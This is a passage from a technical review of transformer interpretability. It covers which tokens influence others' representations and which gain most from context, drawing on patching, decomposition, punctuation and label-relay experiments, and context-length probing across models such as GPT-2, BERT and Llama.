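Models can also recover from changes to the text. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) altered words in prompts for five models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They then copied vectors from the original run into the altered one to see which positions affected the correct answer. They left deletions out of this test because the positions in the two runs would not match. Vectors at the altered words mattered most in early layers, but those at unaltered words mattered more in later layers. Checking only whether the answer stays the same would miss that the changes had spread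 into other tokens' representations.

### Plausible maps and faithful maps

Wiegreffe and Pinter's distinction between plausible and faithful explanations also applies to influence scores, and Kang and colleagues tested the two properties separately. To test faithfulness, they masked random parts of each input 10,000 times and measured how well their scores predicted the outputs. To test plausibility, they compared the highest-scoring sentences with those that people had marked as necessary for answering a question. A poor match could mean that the method failed or that the model used different sentences than people would, and only the masking test can distinguish these two possibilities.

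Influence scores fitted to one set of removals need to be tested on others. *ContextCite* (2024), which describes a method for finding which sources a model used, recommends setting aside a few removals for this test.

### A short protocol

1. State the source, target, layer, change and distance. "Cosine distance at 'she' after layer 5 when 'Anna' replaces 'Maria' in the text" is specific enough for someone else to repeat.
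2. Repeat the change with several replacements, since the RIFT experiments found that two replacements of the same token can have quite different effects.
3. Measure the average similarity of random tokens in each layer, and recompute the map with standardized vectors. If the ranking changes, report both versions.
4. Restore tokens to an altered text as well as changing them in the original, and test likely pairs together.
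5. Compare the map with a score based only on position. If that score predicts the effects equally well, the map is no evidence that content matters.
6. Compare the map with one from a different document, as Maiorca and colleagues did. Any similarity can't come from what the particular text is about.
7. Repeat the measurement on an untrained model with the same architecture. Any pattern that remains doesn't come from training, such as the advantage of early tokens that Chowdhury found in an untrained Qwen2.
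8. Report uncertainty by redrawing whole texts at random, with repeats, and recomputing the result each time. Redrawing single cells would make the result look too certain, because cells from the same text are not independent. To test whether a pattern could be due to chance, shuffle the scores among tokens at similar positions. Holmström and colleagues used the same idea when they shuffled results only within families of models, so that differences between families could not create a correlation.

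## Which tokens influence others most

Words most affect the prediction of other words that often occur near them, and have much less effect on the prediction of words that refer to the same thing. Some tokens, such as punctuation marks and formatting, mean little by themselves but influence many others by passing on information from earlier words. Most of the evidence concerns a model's predictions, and only part of it measures influence on other tokens' representations.

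### Words that often occur together

Oh and Schuler (2023), in *Token-wise Decomposition of Autoregressive Language Model Hidden States for Analyzing Model Predictions*, split the final representation of a left-to-right model into one vector per input token. Like *DecompX*, their method carries the separate vectors through every layer. In the feed-forward step, it replaces the non-linear function φ with its tangent at the value z that the function received:

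φ(z) = φ′(z) z + [ φ(z) − φ′(z) z ]

Each source gets φ′(z) times its part of z. The bracketed term goes into a separate vector for everything that belongs to no token. The parts add up exactly to the model's output.

One can then remove a token's contribution from a prediction without running the model again. The importance of token k for the next word w is

ΔLP = log₂ P(w) − log₂ P(w without k)

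The second probability comes from subtracting k's contribution from the logits before the softmax, with the attention weights left unchanged. A score of 1 means that k's contribution doubled the probability of w.

Oh and Schuler computed this score for a version of Meta's OPT with 125 million parameters, on English news, conversations and other texts. For each of 162,882 predicted words, they took the context word with the highest score and used regression to find out what made that score high. Two of the predictors were versions of pointwise mutual information, which measures how much more often two words occur together than they would by chance:

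PMI = log₂ ( P(a, b) ÷ (P(a) P(b)) )

The regression began with the words' positions, the distance between them and the model's confidence. It then added the other predictors one at a time, starting with the most useful.

| Predictor, in the order added | Coefficient | Gain in log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| PMI of adjacent words | 1.22 | 6,151 |
| PMI of words in the same document | 1.29 | 3,195 |
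| Grammatical dependency between the words | 1.06 | 1,982 |
| Reference to the same thing | 0.12 | 26 |

Typical strong influences were "wedding" on "groom" and "medical" on "hospital". Among the top-ranked words, those further back had higher scores. This doesn't mean that distant words usually matter more, because the regression included only the top word for each prediction, and a distant word may rank first only when its effect is unusually large.

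For the same reason, the regression explains the size of the strongest influence better than it explains which word exerts it. To address this, a further test checked whether the highest-scoring words in a sentence were grammatically linked to the predicted word. They were in 56% of cases, compared with 29% for random earlier words. The match was highest for adjectives and their nouns (83%) and for compound nouns (80%), which also occur together most often. Grammar may therefore contribute less than the 56% suggests. Verbs and their direct objects are an exception, with a match of 70% despite their low PMI.

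When the model predicted a singular name, the top-scoring word belonged to an earlier mention of the same person or thing in 61% of cases. Much of this is probably copying, since 69% of these names repeated a word from an earlier mention. When the model predicted a personal pronoun, the top-scoring word belonged to an earlier mention in only 27% of cases, while choosing the most recent pronoun achieved 37%. This may be consistent with Lepori and McCoy's finding that the noun a pronoun refers to affects the pronoun's representation in BERT, because Oh and Schuler measured what led the model to predict the pronoun before reading it. "Maria" could have little effect on the prediction of "she" and still greatly change the vector at "she" once the model has read the word.

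These results come from one small model and one language. Properties of the source word also matter, whatever its relation to the target. Maiorca and colleagues found an attention profile across 67 models, and grammatical role was its best single predictor. *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) reports that rarer and more specific words had more effect on the output of Llama 3.2-1B.

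### Several cues for the same word

When several words provide the same information, a model may rely on one more than the others. *How Language Models Prioritize Contextual Grammatical Cues?* examined this with Wikipedia biographies in which two to six words indicated the person's gender. In a text that starts "Ron Masak is an American actor", the cues are the two names, "actor" and any later pronouns. The model had to predict the last pronoun. The test set had 1,435 texts, 287 for each number of cues, and the analysis covered only those where the model got the pronoun right. Fine-tuning raised BERT's accuracy from 87% to 98% and GPT-2's from 67% to 78%.

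The researchers used Value Zeroing to measure each cue's influence on the representation from which the model predicts the pronoun. To measure influence on the prediction, they wrote a second version of each text with the gender of every cue reversed. They then copied one token's value vector in a single layer at a time from the second version's run into the original run, and recorded how far the probability of the correct pronoun fell.

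BERT relied most on the first cue, starting in its middle layers. GPT-2 relied most on the last cue and least on the first, especially in layers near the end. Fine-tuning strengthened both tendencies. The two measures agreed except when GPT-2 had only a first name and a surname as cues. Changing the first name then affected the prediction more than changing the surname, probably because a surname gives little information about gender. Replacing the names with "he" or "she" didn't change the general pattern, so the pattern doesn't depend on the first cue being a name.

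The results show which positions supplied the information, but not which words it originally came from. In GPT-2, the vector at "He" can contain information from the earlier words "Ron" and "actor", but the vector at "Ron" can't contain information from the words after it. The copied vectors came from texts in which every cue had changed, so copying the vector at "He" could also bring in changes from earlier cues. Changing only one cue in the text would separate its influence from that of the others. The last cue is also the closest one before the pronoun, so its influence in GPT-2 may simply be due to its position. BERT and GPT-2 differ in their training as well as in whether a token's vector can include information from later tokens, and the comparison can't show which difference is responsible.

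### Full stops and question marks

The representations of punctuation marks can hold a lot of information about the words before them. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) cites earlier work that partly reconstructed the preceding text from a punctuation mark's vector, and other work that found a sentence's sentiment or truth encoded there. These results show that earlier words influence the representations of punctuation marks, but not that the model later uses that information.

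In *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) tested whether punctuation tokens are necessary or sufficient for a model to answer questions correctly. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a 1.3-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model to answer questions about short lists of facts and rules, such as "Harry is tall. Tall people are round. Is Harry round?" All three reached at least 93% accuracy. They then set some tokens' vectors to zero after a chosen layer. They called punctuation necessary if accuracy collapsed when they zeroed the vectors of the full stops and question mark, and sufficient if accuracy stayed high when they zeroed every other vector.

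Punctuation was both necessary and sufficient in five of GPT-2's 12 layers, in one of DeepSeek's 24 and in none of Gemma's. In GPT-2's last five layers, the question mark alone was sufficient. But the example prompts end with the question mark, and a left-to-right model normally predicts from the last position, so any other token there might have passed the same test. Chauhan and colleagues tested only punctuation, so they had no comparison with ordinary words.

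Full stops are better evidence because they occur earlier in the prompt. The researchers took a prompt beginning "Dave is nice", replaced the vector at its first full stop with one from a prompt beginning "Ben is purple", and asked the model whether Ben was purple. In DeepSeek, the share of answers that matched the second prompt jumped from about 20% to 60% at layer 4, then fell back to 20%. The share also peaked at layer 4 in GPT-2, but the replacement hardly changed Gemma's answers at any layer.

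Replacing the vectors of the sentence's words had a large effect in the first layers. This effect had largely disappeared by layer 4 in GPT-2 and dropped sharply at that layer in DeepSeek, which suggests that information had moved from the words to the full stop. Chauhan and colleagues propose that it then moves to the question mark around layer 7 of GPT-2, but they didn't test this by blocking that path. They suggest that Gemma differs because of its context length or because it learned from a larger model's outputs, but the three models differ in too many other ways to confirm either explanation.

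### Labels, templates and separators

Prompts often contain a few worked examples, each with a text and a label, followed by a new text for the model to label. In *Identifying and Analyzing Performance-Critical Tokens in Large Language Models*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2024) divided the tokens of such prompts, apart from the labels, into three groups. Template tokens are the repeated formatting, such as "Article:" and "Answer:". Stopwords are punctuation marks and common function words, and content words are the rest of the example texts. The model read the whole prompt, but the researchers prevented tokens in the new text from attending to one of the groups. Those tokens could always attend to the labels. The table gives average accuracy on six classification tasks, or three for Gemma.

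| Hidden from the new text | OpenLlama 3B | Llama 33B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 58.0% | 81.6% | 80.2% | – |
| Content words | 57.1% | 80.1% | 79.6% | 85.6% |
| Stopwords | 48.1% | 77.3% | 79.4% | 86.0% |
| Template tokens | 34.2% | 48.9% | 57.4% | 81.4% |

Hiding the content words barely changed accuracy, although they greatly outnumber the other tokens. Hiding the template tokens lowered accuracy by 23 to 33 percentage points in the first three models. Gemma's accuracy fell much less, and it was also high (80.4%) when only stopwords were visible, so its stopwords seem able to mostly substitute for the template tokens.

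Template tokens also indicate what kind of answer the model should give. When Bai and colleagues replaced them with the same meaningless string of letters in every example, average accuracy fell from 74.8% to 15.5% in Llama 7B, from 70.4% to 49.3% in Llama 13B, and from 81.6% to 68.2% in Llama 33B. When the letters differed from one example to the next, accuracy in Llama 13B fell further, to 24.3%. The wording and the repetition both matter, so the large effect of hiding template tokens does not only reflect the information they hold about the examples.

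Chen, Shi and colleagues (2024) found a similar role for separators such as commas, full stops and line breaks in longer texts in *SepLLM*. They let each token in Llama-3-8B-Instruct attend only to the first three tokens, the 256 most recent ones and all earlier separators. The model solved 77.2% of a set of maths problems, compared with 77.8% when it could attend to all earlier tokens. Without the earlier separators, it solved 69.7%. Extending the window to 380 recent tokens, which used about as much memory as keeping the separators, raised this only to 70.9%. Keeping one token at regular intervals instead of the separators also gave worse results.

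The experiment shows that the model needs the separators' keys and values. Chen and colleagues infer that each separator holds a summary of the preceding words, partly because separators receive a lot of attention. High attention alone is weak evidence for this, and separators could also help by marking where clauses and steps begin. The researchers also trained models with the same restriction from the start, but those models had to store distant information in the separators, so they provide little evidence about ordinary models.

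### Testing the relay explanation

Tokens with little meaning may have a large effect because they relay information. A full stop, colon or label would first collect information from the words before it, and later tokens would then read it from there. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Label Words are Anchors*, proposed this for labels and tested it on GPT2-XL (48 layers) and GPT-J (6 billion parameters). When they stopped the label words from attending to earlier text in the first five layers, the models' answers changed considerably. Doing the same in the last five layers had little effect, as did isolating other words chosen at random.

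They also tested how much of the examples the models needed. In each version below, the model had access to only part of the material from the examples while it classified the new text. The figures are average accuracy on four tasks.

| Material kept from the examples | GPT2-XL | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 51.9% | 56.8% |
| Representations of labels and formatting | 45.0% | 55.6% |
| Only the text of labels and formatting | 38.8% | 40.8% |
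| Representations of formatting and random other words | 40.0% | 31.5% |

The second and third rows contain the same words, but for the second row the model computed their representations with the full examples in context. The difference of 6 to 15 points therefore comes from the information these representations contain about the examples. Tokens other than labels also hold such information. GPT-J reached 52.3% with the best of 20 random sets of other words that Wang and colleagues tried.

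Bai and colleagues made a similar comparison but deleted the content words from the examples instead of hiding them. Deleting the words also removes their influence on the template tokens and stopwords, which remains possible when they are only hidden.

| Content words | OpenLlama 3B | Llama 7B | Llama 13B | Llama 33B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden from the new text | 57.1% | 72.8% | 70.6% | 80.1% |
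| Deleted from the examples | 44.3% | 54.9% | 65.1% | 70.4% |

Deletion lowered scores by a further 5.5 to 17.9 points. Some of this loss may come from the odd prompts that deletion creates, but the result fits the idea that content words act mainly through other tokens.

*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) reports the most direct test, using Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. The prompts paired sentences with made-up labels, such as "foo" after every pleasant sentence and "bar" after every unpleasant one. The researchers replaced one example's sentence with one of the opposite kind, left its label unchanged, and ran the model again. They then copied the keys and values at the label tokens from the altered run into the original run, one group of layers at a time. They measured the effect in nats, where a change of 1 nat multiplies the odds between the two labels by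 about 2.7. The table shows the results for Llama.

| Change | Effect on the correct label |
|---|---|
| Replacing the sentence in the prompt | −0.23 |
| Copying label tokens, layers 0–6 | −0.02 |
| Copying label tokens, layers 7–13 | −0.15 |
| Copying label tokens, layers 14–20 | −0.15 |
| Copying label tokens, layers 21–27 | −0.04 |

This pattern is expected if the label tokens relay information about the kind of sentence. In the early layers, they don't yet contain that information, and by the last layers, the model has already extracted it from them. The separate effects add up to more than the total effect, so the middle groups must carry some of the same information.

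As a control, Gao and Gao replaced a sentence with a different one of the same kind and length. The answer moved by only 0.08 nats, and copying vectors from that run never moved it by more than 0.06 nats. The new wording may still have changed the label token's representation, but the answer depended almost entirely on whether the sentence was pleasant or unpleasant.

The label tokens' keys carried most of the information about the sentence, while their values carried the identity of the label. The sentence therefore influences the answer by changing which labels the model attends to. Both *DecompX* and Oh and Schuler's decomposition hold the attention weights fixed, so they would attribute this influence to the label token instead.

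A label's influence also depends on the rest of the prompt. Accuracy was about 20% with one example per label and 96% with six. When no label appeared twice, the heads that normally attend to the labels attended mostly to the first token. With four examples and no repeated label, Llama still answered with one of the labels in 67% of cases, and Qwen in 10%.

Information can also travel without relays, and the main relay is sometimes a token other than the label. *Revisiting In-context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models* (Cho et al., 2024) reports that in Llama 3 70B, the token just before the label, such as the colon in "Label:", represented the example text better than the label did. Cho and colleagues then cut individual connections in Llama 3 8B, which had an accuracy of 68.6% with four examples and 50.7% with none.

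| Connection cut in every layer | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| From the example text to the token before its label | −30.6 |
| From that token to the label | −3.4 |
| From the labels to the final position | −10.2 |

Cutting similar numbers of random connections changed accuracy by less than 2 points. Some information evidently bypassed the labels, and it could have reached the final position directly from the colons. If all of it had passed through the labels, cutting either of the last two connections should have removed most of the 17.9 points that the examples added. The first cut left the model less accurate than it was with no examples, so it must have done more than remove useful information.

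The same token can therefore rank high in one layer and low in another. If a prompt contains "The soup was cold -> bar", an early-layer map could show "cold" strongly influencing "bar", while a later-layer map could show "bar" strongly influencing the final position. Similarly, a full stop that scores high in the later layers may be passing on the content of its sentence. One can test this by changing the sentence but keeping the full stop.

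## Which tokens gain most from context

A token can gain from context in three ways. Its representation can vary more from one text to another, its representation can hold more information about the text before it, or the token can become easier to predict. Function words such as "the" and "of" are among the words whose representations vary most. Determiners (such as "the" and "this") and punctuation marks hold the most recoverable information about earlier text. Proper nouns keep becoming easier to predict long after extra context stops helping with most other words.

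A row total in an influence map measures how far other tokens move one representation in one text, which is different from all of these. If context moved a word's vector a long way in the same direction in every text, the word would have a high row total and a high context-mixing ratio, but its representation would hardly vary between texts.

### Variation across contexts

Ethayarajh measured variation with self-similarity, the average cosine similarity between a word's representations in different sentences. For a word that occurs in n sentences, it is

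self-similarity = Σ cos(hⱼ, hₖ) ÷ (n² − n), with the sum running over all ordered pairs of different sentences j and k

Here hⱼ is the word's representation in sentence j. A value of 1 means context makes no difference. Ethayarajh corrected for the narrow cone by subtracting the average similarity between random words in the same layer.

The study compared BERT, GPT-2 and ELMo, an older recurrent model. Self-similarity fell with depth in all three and was close to zero in GPT-2's last layer. Function words had some of the lowest values in every layer. In ELMo, "and", "of", "'s", "the" and "to" had the lowest. These words have few distinct meanings, so Ethayarajh concluded that representations vary mainly because words occur in varied contexts, not because they have several senses.

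That variety also makes self-similarity hard to interpret. "The" can occur in almost any sentence, while "petitioner" occurs mostly in legal ones. The representation of "the" would therefore vary more even if the same change in context affected both words' representations equally.

Wang and Zhang (2022), in *Lost in Context?*, compared only occurrences of a word in the same sense, to remove one source of variety. In BERT's last layer, these occurrences had an average similarity of 0.67, compared with 0.47 for random words. Among nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, nouns generally had the most consistent representations. Words with six or more senses were less consistent than words with fewer, even within a single sense. The labels didn't cover function words, so the study can't confirm the result for them.

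A word's position in its sentence also mattered. The three most consistent words in BERT, including "microscopically" with a similarity of 0.996, all came at the start of their sentences. In one test, the first word's similarity exceeded that of random words by 0.42, compared with 0.22 for the second to fourth words. Putting "She said:" before each sentence reduced the 0.42 difference to 0.31.

Wang and Zhang also replaced each word with BERT's mask token, and the similarity fell only from 0.67 to 0.64, so the contexts alone produced similar vectors. A stable representation can therefore mean either that context adds little or that it adds much the same thing each time.

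Keeping the sentence and changing the word avoids this ambiguity. Periti and colleagues did this with BERT and two multilingual models, and measured the distance between the representations of the original word and its replacement. If context alone determined the representation, the distance would be zero. They expressed each distance as a share of the average for random replacements in the same layer. When they replaced nouns, adjectives and adverbs with synonyms or antonyms, the distance was 60% to 80% of that average in the first layer and fell to 50% to 60% in later layers. For verbs, it fell from about 90% to 60% to 70%, so context seems to take effect later for them.

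When the replacement was a random word, the distance hardly changed with depth. Periti and colleagues interpret this as a sign that context has little effect on a word that doesn't fit. However, they divided the distances by the average for random replacements, which would keep the random-word distance nearly constant whatever the effect of context. They report reaching the same conclusions with other divisors.

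### Words that carry little information

*Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* deals with the variety problem by putting every word in the same contexts. The researchers tested ten models, from BERT-base to the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3, on about 800 words in 16 categories, including names of famous people, common and rare nouns, prepositions, pronouns and interjections.

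They first measured each word's static information, which is how much the word shifts a model's answers to questions about it:

1. Put the word into 150 questions, such as one about its gender, and compute the probability of each possible answer.
2. For each question, average the answer probabilities over all the words. This average stands for a question about no word in particular.
3. Measure how far the word's answers differ from that average.
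4. Average the differences over the 150 questions.

In symbols,

static information of w = average over questions i of JS( Pᵢ(w), P̄ᵢ )

Pᵢ(w) is the distribution of answers to question i for word w, and P̄ᵢ is the average distribution. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and larger the more they differ.

Rare words and words with specific meanings had more static information. For example, a famous name such as "Newton" had more than an ordinary first name. The general pattern was the same in all ten models. The choice of questions may have contributed to this, because many were about properties such as continent, material or occupation, which make sense for names and objects but not for "of".

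The researchers then measured absorption, or how much context changes a word's representation. They put every word into the same 128 sentence templates and, in each layer, computed the average cosine similarity between each word's 128 representations. Lower similarity means more absorption. In most models and layers, words with less static information absorbed more.

Two checks gave the same result. The first excluded ungrammatical combinations, such as a preposition in a noun's place. The second used only words that the tokenizer splits into exactly two tokens. Rare words often consist of several tokens, and the later ones can attend to the earlier ones, which could make the whole word look stable. The second check makes this explanation unlikely for most categories. It is weaker evidence for prepositions, because the common ones are usually single tokens, and those that remained were probably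 phrases such as "next to".

Vector length could still explain some of the correlation. If informative words start with longer vectors, they would look more stable even if they received just as much from context. Directly measuring how much context adds to each vector would settle this. The result agrees with Brunner and colleagues' gradient measurements in BERT, where content words also kept more of their own input than function words did.

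### Where the information comes from

The researchers acknowledge that absorption shows which words receive information but not which words supply it. If words with little information drew equally on all their neighbours, absorption would reveal nothing about the sources.

Researchers first tested whether words draw equally on their neighbours. They ran the model on a short sequence such as "Newton, he" and saved the representation of "he". They then copied it into questions about "he" alone and measured how much the answers changed. They did the same with "she" and with two other kinds of pairs.

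| Earlier word | Later word |
|---|---|
| Male or female name | "he" or "she" |
| Noun for a living being or for a thing | "who" or "which" |
| Singular or plural noun | "is" or "are" |

Context words changed the answers more for words that matched them. In layer 5 of Llama 3.2-1B, for instance, "student" changed the answers for "who" more than for "which". The test measures changes in the answers, not how far a representation moved, so "Newton" may move "she" just as far as "he" but in a direction the questions don't detect.

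To find out why some words supply more than others, the researchers examined the matrices inside each attention head. One product of matrices determines how strongly a target attends to a source, and another determines what the source adds to the target. Singular value decomposition splits a matrix into simple parts, each with an input direction, an output direction and a strength. If t and s are the representations of the target and the source, then

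attention score before scaling = Σ λᵢ (qᵢ·t)(kᵢ·s)

length of the source's contribution before weighting = √ Σ ωⱼ² (vⱼ·s)²

Here qᵢ, kᵢ and vⱼ are directions, and λᵢ and ωⱼ are strengths. Pairing qᵢ with kᵢ makes a head selective, because a source scores highly only with targets that point along the matching direction. The length of the contribution depends only on the source.

For every head in Llama 3.2-1B and a fifth of those in Llama 3-8B, the researchers measured how strongly each word pointed along the head's three strongest directions of each kind. Words with more static information pointed more strongly along these directions, especially the k and v directions.

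The result for v supports the idea that informative words make longer contributions. The result for k is weaker evidence that these words attract more attention, because the researchers ignored the sign of each projection. A strong projection onto k lowers the attention score when the signs of the two projections differ.

They also intervened on one head in layer 11 of Llama 3.2-1B, which made "pumpkin" attend to an earlier "Halloween". Setting the strength of one pair of query and key directions to zero weakened that attention, so the pair did affect it. Showing that such directions generally determine which words act as sources would require repeating the experiment on many heads.

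A word's role may also change from layer to layer. The researchers suggest that a word with little information of its own could absorb some from other words and then become a source itself, which would fit the relay explanation for labels and full stops.

### Information about earlier text

A representation can vary a lot without making the earlier text easy to recover. Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Microscope*, measured recoverability directly. They took one token's vectors from all layers, combined them into a single vector e with a small trained network, and gave e to a trained copy of the model. The copy then tried to reproduce everything before the token. The score is

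C = −log P(preceding text | e)

A lower score means the earlier text is easier to reconstruct from the token's vectors. On fragments of Wikipedia articles, determiners and punctuation marks had the lowest average scores in models from the OPT, Phi and Llama families. Prepositions also scored low, while nouns and adjectives scored highest. The result for nouns is surprising because a noun such as "hospital" is a strong clue to what came before it.

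The LLM-Microscope score measures how easily a trained network can recover the preceding text from a token's vector, not whether the vector contains that information. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that two different texts almost always produce different vectors at the last position of a left-to-right model. It also reports no identical vectors in billions of comparisons across six models. Since every token is the last token of the text up to that point, a noun's vector also identifies everything before it in principle. The differences between vectors may be tiny, however, and rounding the numbers can erase them.

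*The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* reports a stricter test on full stops in seven language models. The researchers trained separate networks to reproduce a sentence or list word for word from the full stop's vector in one layer at a time.

| Text before the full stop | Exact reconstructions |
|---|---|
| Simple sentences, such as "The spy helped the poet" | 100% |
| Lists of three to five nouns | Usually above 85% |
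| Sentences with more varied grammar | Usually above 50% |

The perfect score on the simple sentences is limited evidence of how much a full stop can hold, because those sentences used only 80 nouns and 16 verbs. That gives about 100,000 possible sentences, and 17 bits are enough to identify one. The lists and varied sentences are better evidence that a full stop can hold detailed information, including word order. The study didn't try the same reconstruction from nouns, so it can't confirm that full stops hold more information than nouns do.

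### What happens when the small words are gone

If function words and punctuation store context that a model needs, removing them should make its answers worse. Razzhigaev and colleagues tested this on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and BABILong, which scatters relevant facts through up to 4,000 tokens of other text. The table shows Llama-3-8B's accuracy.

| Removed from the text | MMLU | BABILong |
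|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.430 | 0.388 |
| Articles ("a", "an", "the") | 0.415 | 0.389 |
| Punctuation | 0.419 | 0.359 |
| Stopwords (common function words) | 0.365 | 0.331 |
| Stopwords and punctuation | 0.351 | 0.307 |
| Only what GPT-4o judged safe to remove | 0.403 | 0.360 |

Guessing on MMLU's four-option questions would score 0.25, so removing stopwords and punctuation reduced the model's lead over guessing by 44%. Razzhigaev and colleagues regard these results as evidence that small words store important context.

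But the deletions also damaged the text. Stopwords carry meaning, and a question without them may be ambiguous. The researchers told GPT-4o to remove words only where the meaning would stay the same, but the model being tested still had to read text unlike most of its training data. They didn't remove similar numbers of nouns or random words for comparison. The results for articles also fit poorly with the storage explanation. Articles are determiners, which did best in the reconstruction test, yet removing them lowered scores only slightly on MMLU and not at all on BABILong. Other tokens may have stored the same information once the articles were gone.

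O'Connor and Andreas (2021), in *What Context Features Can Transformer Language Models Use?*, separated lost information from damaged text by training new models on the altered text. Their models had the same design as GPT-2 and learned from Wikipedia articles. Each model read 512 tokens of altered context and then predicted the intact text that followed. They calculated

share of information lost = (L_altered − L_full) ÷ (L_none − L_full)

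L is the model's average loss (lower is better) with the altered context, the full context or no extra context. Keeping only the nouns and verbs lost 13% of the information useful for predicting the next 256 tokens, and keeping only the nouns lost 20%. For the 256 tokens after that, keeping only nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs gave slightly better predictions than the full text. O'Connor and Andreas suggest that the shorter context reduced overfitting.

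Deleting function words from the context only at test time made the predictions of a model trained on ordinary text much worse. These words contained little information that a model needed, so most of the damage came from the text being unfamiliar. The drop on MMLU could have the same cause.

But this experiment doesn't rule out that ordinary models depend on function words to store context, because a model trained without those words can learn to use nouns instead. O'Connor and Andreas also altered only distant context, whereas the MMLU test removed words from the question itself.

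Intervening inside the model is better than changing the text, but it can also disturb the model. Chauhan and colleagues found that GPT-2 answered well when they kept only the question mark's vector after layer 4 and set all the others to zero. When they also kept the vectors of ordinary words but not those of the full stops, accuracy fell as they kept a larger share of the words. Keeping more vectors can't remove information, so the unusual mixture itself must have disrupted the model. The experiments that hid separators or template tokens from later tokens are stronger evidence of storage, because the model could still use the hidden tokens while processing the text around them.

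### Becoming easier to predict

Cífka and Liutkus (2022), in *Black-box language model explanation by context length probing*, measured how much each additional token of context improves a prediction. The model predicts the same token from one preceding token, then from two, and so on up to 1,023. The gain from c tokens of context is

gain(c) = log P(token | last c tokens) − log P(token | last token)

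If the probability of a name rises from 0.1% to 25%, for example, the gain is ln 250, or about 5.5.

In one pass over a text, a model makes a prediction at every position, each with a different amount of context. Starting a new pass at each token therefore covers every combination of token and context length in about as many passes as the text has tokens.

Cífka and Liutkus tested two versions of GPT-2 and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J on eight English documents totaling 20,672 tokens. Most of the improvement in prediction came from the nearest 256 tokens. For most parts of speech, GPT-J's predictions stopped improving noticeably after 16 to 64 tokens. Proper nouns were the hardest words to predict from a short context, but their predictions kept improving as the context grew. With at least 162 tokens of context, they were easier to predict than common nouns, and the gap kept growing with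 more context.

Copying probably explains much of the gain from longer context, including Oh and Schuler's results for names. A longer context is more likely to include an earlier mention of the same name, which the model can copy.

The method also gives a score for each context token, based on how much closer the prediction comes to the full-context prediction when that token joins the context:

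score of token m = D(context starting after m) − D(context starting at m)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the full-context prediction, which measures how much the shorter context leaves out. When GPT-J predicted "birds" after "mortally afraid of", the tokens that improved the prediction most included "owl", which appeared two sentences earlier. Proper nouns had the highest average scores of any part of speech, by a smaller margin in the smallest model.

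These scores depend on the order in which tokens are added to the context. A distant token gets credit only for what nearer tokens have not already provided, whereas a Shapley value would average over all orders. Cífka and Liutkus therefore warn against taking a high score to mean that a token is important by itself. The small number of documents also makes the exact crossing point of 162 tokens uncertain.

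### Why different tokens come out on top

Function words gain most from context when the measure is variation or recoverable context, while proper nouns gain most when it is predictability. These results conflict less than they seem to, because a left-to-right model predicts each token from the position before it. In "Maria works at the hospital", the vector at "the" has to contain any context that makes "hospital" more likely. At "hospital", the word's own embedding identifies it, and the vector has to help predict the next token.

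*LLM-based Embeddings* (2026) attributes this to training, which adjusts the last layer's vector to predict the next token rather than to summarize the text. Two texts with very different meanings can therefore have similar vectors where both are about to continue with the same word, such as "done" in "the CEO said the deal was done".

Determiners and prepositions often come just before nouns and names, which can depend on distant context. A full stop comes before a new sentence, which could begin in many ways. Nouns often come before a function word or punctuation mark, which a model can usually predict from grammar and a few nearby words. This would explain why earlier text is easier to recover from the vectors at function words. One could test this by checking whether earlier text is easier to reconstruct from the vector at "the" when the next noun depends on distant context than when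 it is predictable from nearby words.

Next-word prediction can't explain all the variation, because function words also vary strongly in BERT, which learns to fill in hidden words instead. Their low static information explains this better. When a word contributes little information of its own, context determines more of its representation.

Proper nouns are the clearest example of why the measures need separate names. Earlier mentions can make "Newton" much easier to predict, but after reading the word, a model changes the word's representation less than that of a typical function word. In a left-to-right model's influence map, the context that helped predict "Newton" would appear in the row for the token before it.
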